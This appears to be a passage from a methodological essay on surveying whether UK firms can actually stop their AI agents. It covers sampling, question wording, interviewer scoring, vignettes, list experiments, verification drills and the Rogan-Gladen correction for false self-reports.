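A better survey could cover private UK firms with at least ten employees and at least one agent doing real work. Vendors' headlines often describe "organisations" instead, a population that nobody can list. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) reports that 1.4 million UK businesses have employees and that 81% of them have fewer than ten, which leaves about 270,000 firms to sample from. Interviewers would first ask whether the firm has an agent. If it doesn't, they would end the interview, and the researchers would report such firms separately instead of counting them as unable to stop an agent.

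The researchers also need a list of businesses to sample from. The US Census Bureau uses its own Business Register. The British breaches survey used an official register until its 2022/2023 round, when it switched to Market Location, a commercial database with better telephone coverage. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* uses the same database, partly because it includes firms not registered for VAT or payroll tax.

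The U.S. Census Bureau selects the same percentage of firms from each stratum, usually a combination of sector and state. That works for a sample of 1.2 million, but in a British sample of 2,000 businesses it would produce only about 20 with 250 or more employees. The breaches survey therefore contacts a disproportionate number of large firms, which made up 7% of its latest business interviews, and then weights their answers back down to 1% of the total. This reduces precision somewhat, so its 2,112 interviews are only as informative as 1,376 from a simple random sample.

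Finding 1,000 firms with agents would take a lot of calls. In the breaches survey, 7% of the businesses in the sample that the researchers used gave a full interview. If the new survey did as well and 20% of firms had an agent, the researchers would have to try

1,000 / (0.07 × 0.20) ≈ 71,000 firms

compared with the 29,240 in the breaches survey. They could save calls by concentrating on large firms and knowledge-intensive industries, where Bonney and colleagues found more use of AI. If 40% of the firms they tried had an agent, they would need about 36,000.

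With a response rate of 7%, the results could be heavily biased, even though interviewers called each business at least seven times unless they got a result sooner. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology points out that a low response rate doesn't prove bias. A useful check would be to compare firms that answered on the first call with those that answered on the seventh. If the later firms have weaker controls, the firms that never answered may have even weaker ones.

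Random selection is still worth the effort because the researchers know whom they invited. The British government used a self-selecting online sample for its security surveys from 2012 to 2015, and it considers that those results cannot be compared with the results of the random surveys that followed.

### Choosing the agent and the people to ask

A firm may be able to stop one of its agents but not another. The survey would therefore ask for a list of the firm's agents and pick one at random to ask about. At the retailer, this could be the refund agent or marketing's voucher agent. Agents missing from the list can't be selected, so the interviewer should also ask how the firm compiled it. The finance department's record of payments to AI suppliers might reveal a few of the missing ones.

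Counting each firm equally would give the average share of a firm's agents that staff can stop. To estimate the share of all agents, the researchers would weight each firm's answer by the number of agents on its list.

A survey of agents should also let firms report large numbers of agents, and it should publish the median number per firm instead of the average. The breaches survey's software used to limit some answers to 999, and a review found 12 cases in which respondents had tried to give a higher number. That survey now also reports median costs instead of averages.

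The survey would put different questions to different people. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), which surveys executives in several countries, argues that senior executives have "the best line of sight". That may be true of a company's plans for AI, but an executive is unlikely to know what happened to the refund queue. The operations manager could say who stopped the refund agent, and the engineer in charge of the payment system could say whether the agent's key still worked afterwards. Both should have time to check their records.

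In 100 of the firms, a second person should answer the same questions separately. Bloom, Lemos and colleagues (2016), in *International Data on Measuring Management Practices*, did this for the World Management Survey, a study of how firms are run. They interviewed a second manager at 222 firms, using a different interviewer, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.51. They concluded that about half of the variation in the scores was measurement error. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging two people's answers would raise the reliability to

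2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

provided their errors are unrelated.

### The questions

Instead of asking "Can you stop your agents?", the interviewer would ask about the last time somebody did. The interview would begin with a definition:

> An AI agent is software that uses AI to take actions in other systems, over several steps, without a person directing each step. It might send messages, change records or make payments. My questions are about [name of agent]. By "stop", I mean halting its work because of a problem or as a test. Pauses to correct it or give it information don't count. You can check your records at any time, and "don't know" is a useful answer.

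The six questions and their answer options would be:

1. "When did a person or an automatic rule last stop [agent]?" Within the past month / one to 12 months ago / more than 12 months ago / never / don't know / not applicable, because it isn't doing real work yet.
2. "When did staff last stop [agent] as a test?" Within the past month / one to 12 months ago / more than 12 months ago / never tested / don't know / not applicable, because it isn't doing real work yet.
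3. "Thinking about the most recent stop, who or what stopped it?" The person supervising it / another member of staff / the supplier / an automatic rule / don't know.
4. "How many minutes passed between the order to stop and the agent's last action in any system? Please include actions that were already in a queue." Number of minutes / nobody measured it / don't know.
5. "After the stop, what did staff find when they checked (a) queued actions, (b) other agents or programs it had started, (c) its logins and keys, and (d) anything that could restart it?" For each: no longer active / still active / nobody checked / not applicable, because it has none / don't know.
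6. "What evidence of that stop could you show us?" Logs from the systems it acts on / logs from the agent's own software / a written report / none / don't know. Choose all that apply.

Respondents who say that nobody has ever stopped the agent, or that they don't know, would skip questions 3 to 6. Everyone whose agent is doing real work would then answer yes, no or don't know to a stricter version of the usual question: "If the staff on duty ordered [agent] to stop now, would all its actions end within five minutes?" The drills would test these answers.

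A particular stop has a date and perhaps a log, so the respondent has something to look up. Verì likewise asked people at the software company about a recent, concrete task, an approach inspired by an interview method called the Critical Incident Technique. But Verì did not observe anyone's work, so we can't tell from the study whether such answers are more accurate. Respondents may also remember a stop from ten months ago poorly, which is why question 6 is about evidence.

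A survey needs to separate firms that have never tested stopping an agent, firms that don't know whether they have, and firms to which the question doesn't apply. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 firms have tested a stop, 250 have never tested one, 350 don't know and 100 have no agent doing real work yet. Among the 900 firms to which the question applies, the share that has never tested could be anywhere from 28% to 67%, depending on how many of the firms that don't know have in fact tested. A headline that 70% "have not tested" would count all three groups as failures. Even the breaches survey merges "no" and "don't know" in some of its summary variables, though its data file also keeps the separate answers.

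The wording above would need testing on real respondents. Before the latest round of the breaches survey, researchers tried the new questions in eight long interviews and then ran a pilot of 22. Respondents in the pilot struggled with the word "pseudonymisation", and some interviewers couldn't pronounce it, so the researchers removed it. "Sub-agent" and "session token" might well have to be removed too.

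The breaches survey already asks whether an organisation has "specific cyber security practices or processes" for managing AI risks. It also asks this of organisations that are only considering AI. A retailer could truthfully answer yes because it bans staff from pasting customer data into a chatbot, even if nobody there can stop the refund agent.

### Interviewers who score the answers

In the World Management Survey, interviewers score managers' answers rather than asking managers to rate themselves. To score monitoring, for example, the interviewer starts with an open question about how the manager monitors production, asks for examples, and then gives a score from 1 to 5 using a written grid. The manager doesn't know the answers are being scored, and the interviewer doesn't know how well the firm performs.

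An agent survey could use the same method alongside its fixed questions. The interviewer might ask, "What happened the last time you stopped the refund agent?" If nobody had ever stopped it, the interviewer could ask, "What would you do first if you had to stop it now?" A respondent who couldn't name a way to stop the agent would score 1. A 3 would mean that staff had a stop button but hadn't checked what kept running after it was pressed. A 5 would mean that they had timed a stop and checked the payment queue, the other agents and the logins. A manager who would have ticked "yes" on a form might reveal in conversation that she has never looked at the payment queue.

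Bloom and colleagues consider open interviews more accurate than fixed-answer questionnaires because interviewers can probe. Their interviews had a response rate of about 40%, compared with the 5% to 10% that private companies often get. But open interviews didn't produce more consistent scores. When two managers at the same plant separately filled in a related fixed-answer questionnaire, their scores had a correlation of 0.5, almost the same as the 0.51 for interviews. The interview test was somewhat harder, since the interviewer changed as well as the manager, and consistent scores aren't necessarily accurate. Still, a sponsor might hesitate to pay $400 to $500 for an interview when the questionnaire cost about $35 per response.

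Interviewers and their supervisors account for much of the cost. *World Management Survey at 18* (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, 2021) describes using one supervisor for every five interviewers. The supervisor listens to many of the calls and scores them independently. The paper also describes a cheaper version with a scoring grid so detailed that interviewers need less training. This version would suit a survey about agents, where many of the points are matters of fact.

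The World Management Survey's secrecy would suit a survey of agent control less well. Its interviewers avoid the words "survey" and "research", which would be a poor way to start with a company that must later let researchers test its payment system. Interviewers for the agent survey could explain the study's purpose honestly and withhold only the scoring grid.

### Anchoring vignettes

Respondents also apply different standards. A survey could account for this with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary cases that everyone rates on the same scale as their own case. For example, respondents could rate their own firm's control from 1 to 5 and then rate this hotel's: "Staff can stop the booking agent with a button. Bookings already in the queue still go through."

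Suppose the retailer's manager gives both her firm and the hotel a 4, while a bank's security engineer gives the bank a 2 and the hotel a 1. The retailer has the higher raw score, but the bank ranks higher once each firm is compared with the hotel in the vignette, because the engineer rated the bank above the hotel and the manager rated the retailer the same as the hotel.

This works only if people apply the same standard to the hotel as to their own firm, and if everyone understands the description in the same way. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (2015) tested both assumptions using health surveys that included 52,388 people in ten countries. The results for the first were encouraging, but people from different countries and social groups thought the same vignette described quite different levels of health, so the method did not make their answers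 comparable. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* found that pictures saved a lot of time and helped people tell the cases apart, but differences in interpretation remained a problem.

The same could easily happen with agents. An engineer might assume that the hotel's agent keeps its login after the stop, while a manager might not think about logins at all. Vignettes also can't correct for ignorance, since a manager who doesn't know about her own queue will overrate her firm no matter how she rates the hotel. Vignettes would be worth trying on a small group, but the main survey can rely on factual questions, which leave less room for respondents to apply different standards.

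### List experiments

A list experiment lets people admit something sensitive without telling the interviewer directly. The researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group hears four harmless statements, such as "We changed our payroll supplier this year", and says only how many are true. The other group does the same with those four plus a sensitive one, such as "Nobody has ever tested whether we can stop our agent." If the first group averages 1.8 true statements and the second 2.2, the researchers estimate that the sensitive statement is true of 40% of firms.

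The price is a large loss of precision. If 1,000 firms answer a direct question and 40% say yes, the margin of error is 3 points. In a list experiment with two groups of 500, the harmless statements add their own random variation. If the number of true harmless statements has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the sensitive statement, the margin is

1.96 × √(1/500 + (1 + 0.4 × 0.6)/500) ≈ 0.13

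or 13 points. The researchers would need nearly 19 times as many firms to match the precision of the direct question.

The secrecy also prevents researchers from comparing a firm's answer with its drill. Like vignettes, a list experiment doesn't help when respondents are honestly mistaken. It could be useful in a very large official survey about something firms really want to hide, such as an agent that harmed customers. It seems unnecessary for untested stop buttons, since nearly a quarter of the AI users in Kiteworks' annual survey openly admitted to having one.

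### Drills at a random subsample

None of these methods shows whether an answer is true. Pan and colleagues see direct audits of agents in use as a complement to interviews and surveys, and are working on such audits as a follow-up.

In the new survey, researchers would pick 200 of the 1,000 firms at random for a drill on the agent they had answered questions about. A firm would succeed if all the agent's actions ended within five minutes of the order to stop, the same standard as in the final survey question. The researchers watching the drill shouldn't know how the firm answered, so that they don't give a confident manager the benefit of the doubt. The drill should happen within a few weeks of the interview, before the firm changes the agent.

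### Correcting the survey

The drills show how often each kind of firm says yes. Let *T* be the true share of firms that can stop the agent. Let *s* be the share of those firms that say yes, and *f* the share of the other firms that also say yes. The share of all firms that say yes, *y*, is then

*y* = *T* × *s* + (1 − *T*) × *f*

Multiplying out the bracket gives *y* = *f* + *T* × (*s* − *f*), and solving for *T* gives

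*T* = (*y* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They call *s* the sensitivity of the test and 1 − *f* its specificity.

Suppose 60% of firms say they can stop their agent. The drills show that 95% of firms that can stop it say yes, and so do 40% of firms that can't. The corrected share is

(0.60 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) ≈ 0.36

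or 36%. Of 1,000 firms, about 364 can stop the agent, and 346 of them say yes. Another 636 can't, but 254 of them also say yes, which makes up the 600.

The result depends heavily on *f*. If 30% of the firms that can't stop their agent said yes, the corrected share would be 46%, and if 50% did, it would be 22%. If *f* were above 60%, the formula would give a negative share, a sign that the error rates don't fit the survey.

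A small number of drills therefore leaves a lot of uncertainty. For a survey of *N* firms, with error rates from *m* drills at a similar mix of other firms, the margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*y*(1 − *y*)/*N* + (*T* × *s*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *T*) × *f*(1 − *f*))/*m*) / (*s* − *f*)

When the drills take place at a random part of the same survey, there is a more precise method. The researchers can work out how many firms passed among those that said yes and among those that didn't, and weight the two results. If 69 of 120 firms that said yes passed, and 4 of 80 others did, the estimate is

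0.60 × 69/120 + 0.40 × 4/80 ≈ 0.365

This method can also treat "don't know" as a third group. The table compares the margins of error for the invented survey of 1,000 firms, assuming simple random samples. The last column is calculated without the questionnaires.

| Number of drills | Rogan-Gladen, drills at other firms | Weighting, drills within the survey | Drills alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 points | 11 points | 13 points |
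| 100 | 16 points | 8 points | 9 points |
| 200 | 12 points | 6 points | 7 points |
| 400 | 9 points | 4 points | 5 points |

The uncorrected 60% has a margin of only 3 points, but it is 24 points too high. The table also shows that the yes-or-no answers add little precision because so many of them are wrong. With 200 drills, the questionnaires improve precision about as much as 60 more drills would. They are still worth having because they show why firms fail, such as when nobody checked the queue. They also let the survey be repeated more cheaply the next year, using the Rogan-Gladen formula with the old error rates, as long as the questions stay the same and firms haven't become much better at judging themselves.

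### Refusal and legal risk

Many firms would refuse a drill. If 100 of the 200 firms agreed and 36 of them passed, the pass rate for all 200 could be from 18%, if every firm that refused would have failed, to 68%, if every one would have passed. The researchers can narrow this range only by making assumptions. They could compare the survey answers of firms that agreed and firms that refused, or ask those that refused for a log of the last time they stopped an agent.

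Lawyers would reasonably object that a failed drill creates a record that the company knew about a fault, which a customer, regulator or insurer might later demand to see. The researchers could store the result under a code, destroy the link to the company's name after the analysis, and publish no result for a group of fewer than ten companies. The researchers and the company should agree in writing who pays if the drill goes wrong. The researchers should also tell the company at once about any dangerous fault, since keeping quiet to protect the study would put the company's customers at risk.

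A statistical office is better placed to keep answers confidential than a private research firm, because a court might still order the firm to hand over its records, even if it promised confidentiality. Federal law makes the answers to the U.S. Census Bureau's business survey confidential, according to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A* (2025).

Governments can also require firms to answer surveys. The American management questionnaire that Bloom and colleagues describe was mandatory and had a response rate of about 80%, compared with about 10% for the Census Bureau's voluntary AI questions. Requiring a company to interrupt a working payment system for research would be much harder to justify than requiring it to answer questions.

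### Cost and who could pay

Scoring 1,000 interviews at $500 each would cost $500,000. If a drill cost $3,000, including researchers' time and a payment to the firm, 200 drills would cost another $600,000. The total of $1.1 million excludes the screening calls and the analysis. The price of a drill is a guess, and a drill at a bank with complicated systems could cost far more than one at a retailer.

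Official surveys cost much less per response. The Census Bureau expected its business survey to cost the government about $2.2 million a year and bring in 636,000 responses, or about $3.50 each. But it valued the time businesses would spend answering at $5.5 million, so respondents bear most of the total cost. An agent survey with long interviews and drills should count respondents' time too.

The cheapest way to start would be to add the six questions to the British breaches survey, which the science ministry and the Home Office paid for in its latest round. If 10% of the 2,112 businesses surveyed had agents, about 211 could answer, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points after weighting. That is precise enough to tell whether untested agents are common or rare. The 2026/2027 round is already under way, according to the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey* page, so the questions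 would probably have to wait for the following round.

Insurers could help pay for the drills, since they would like to know which answers on an application form predict that a company can actually stop its agents. A single vendor would find it hard to justify spending $1.1 million for publicity, but several vendors could share the cost, provided an independent group chose the questions and published every result.

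### A version for an ordinary budget

A vendor with a normal survey budget could still ask the six questions. It could interview 300 people from an opt-in panel, check their jobs through their work email addresses, and ask each about one randomly chosen agent. Two people could score the open answers without knowing which firm each answer describes. The headline shouldn't make claims about "organisations" in general.

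The vendor should spend any remaining money on drills at firms that say yes. Their answers are the most doubtful, whereas in the invented survey hardly any of the other firms could stop their agent. A researcher could watch by video call while staff stop the agent and show the payment log. Suppose 60% of the 300 respondents say yes, and 18 of 30 randomly chosen firms from that group pass. The share of all respondents who say yes and would pass is then about

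0.60 × 18/30 = 0.36

with a margin of about 11 points from the drills. A vendor that can't afford any drills could borrow error rates from a larger study that used the same questions, and publish a range. With a false-yes rate between 30% and 50%, for example, a reported 60% would become 22% to 46%. The borrowed rates may not suit a panel, whose members may know less about their firms than the people in the original study.

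As well as disclosing the items listed in professional codes, the vendor should state the margin of error in plain words. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) criticises that official survey for explaining uncertainty in an overly complex way, and recommends showing the margin of error beside the sample and population sizes. If the vendor used a panel sample, it should also say that such a sample has no true margin of error.

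The press release could then lead with an observed result, such as "Of 30 companies that said they could stop an AI agent within five minutes, 18 did."
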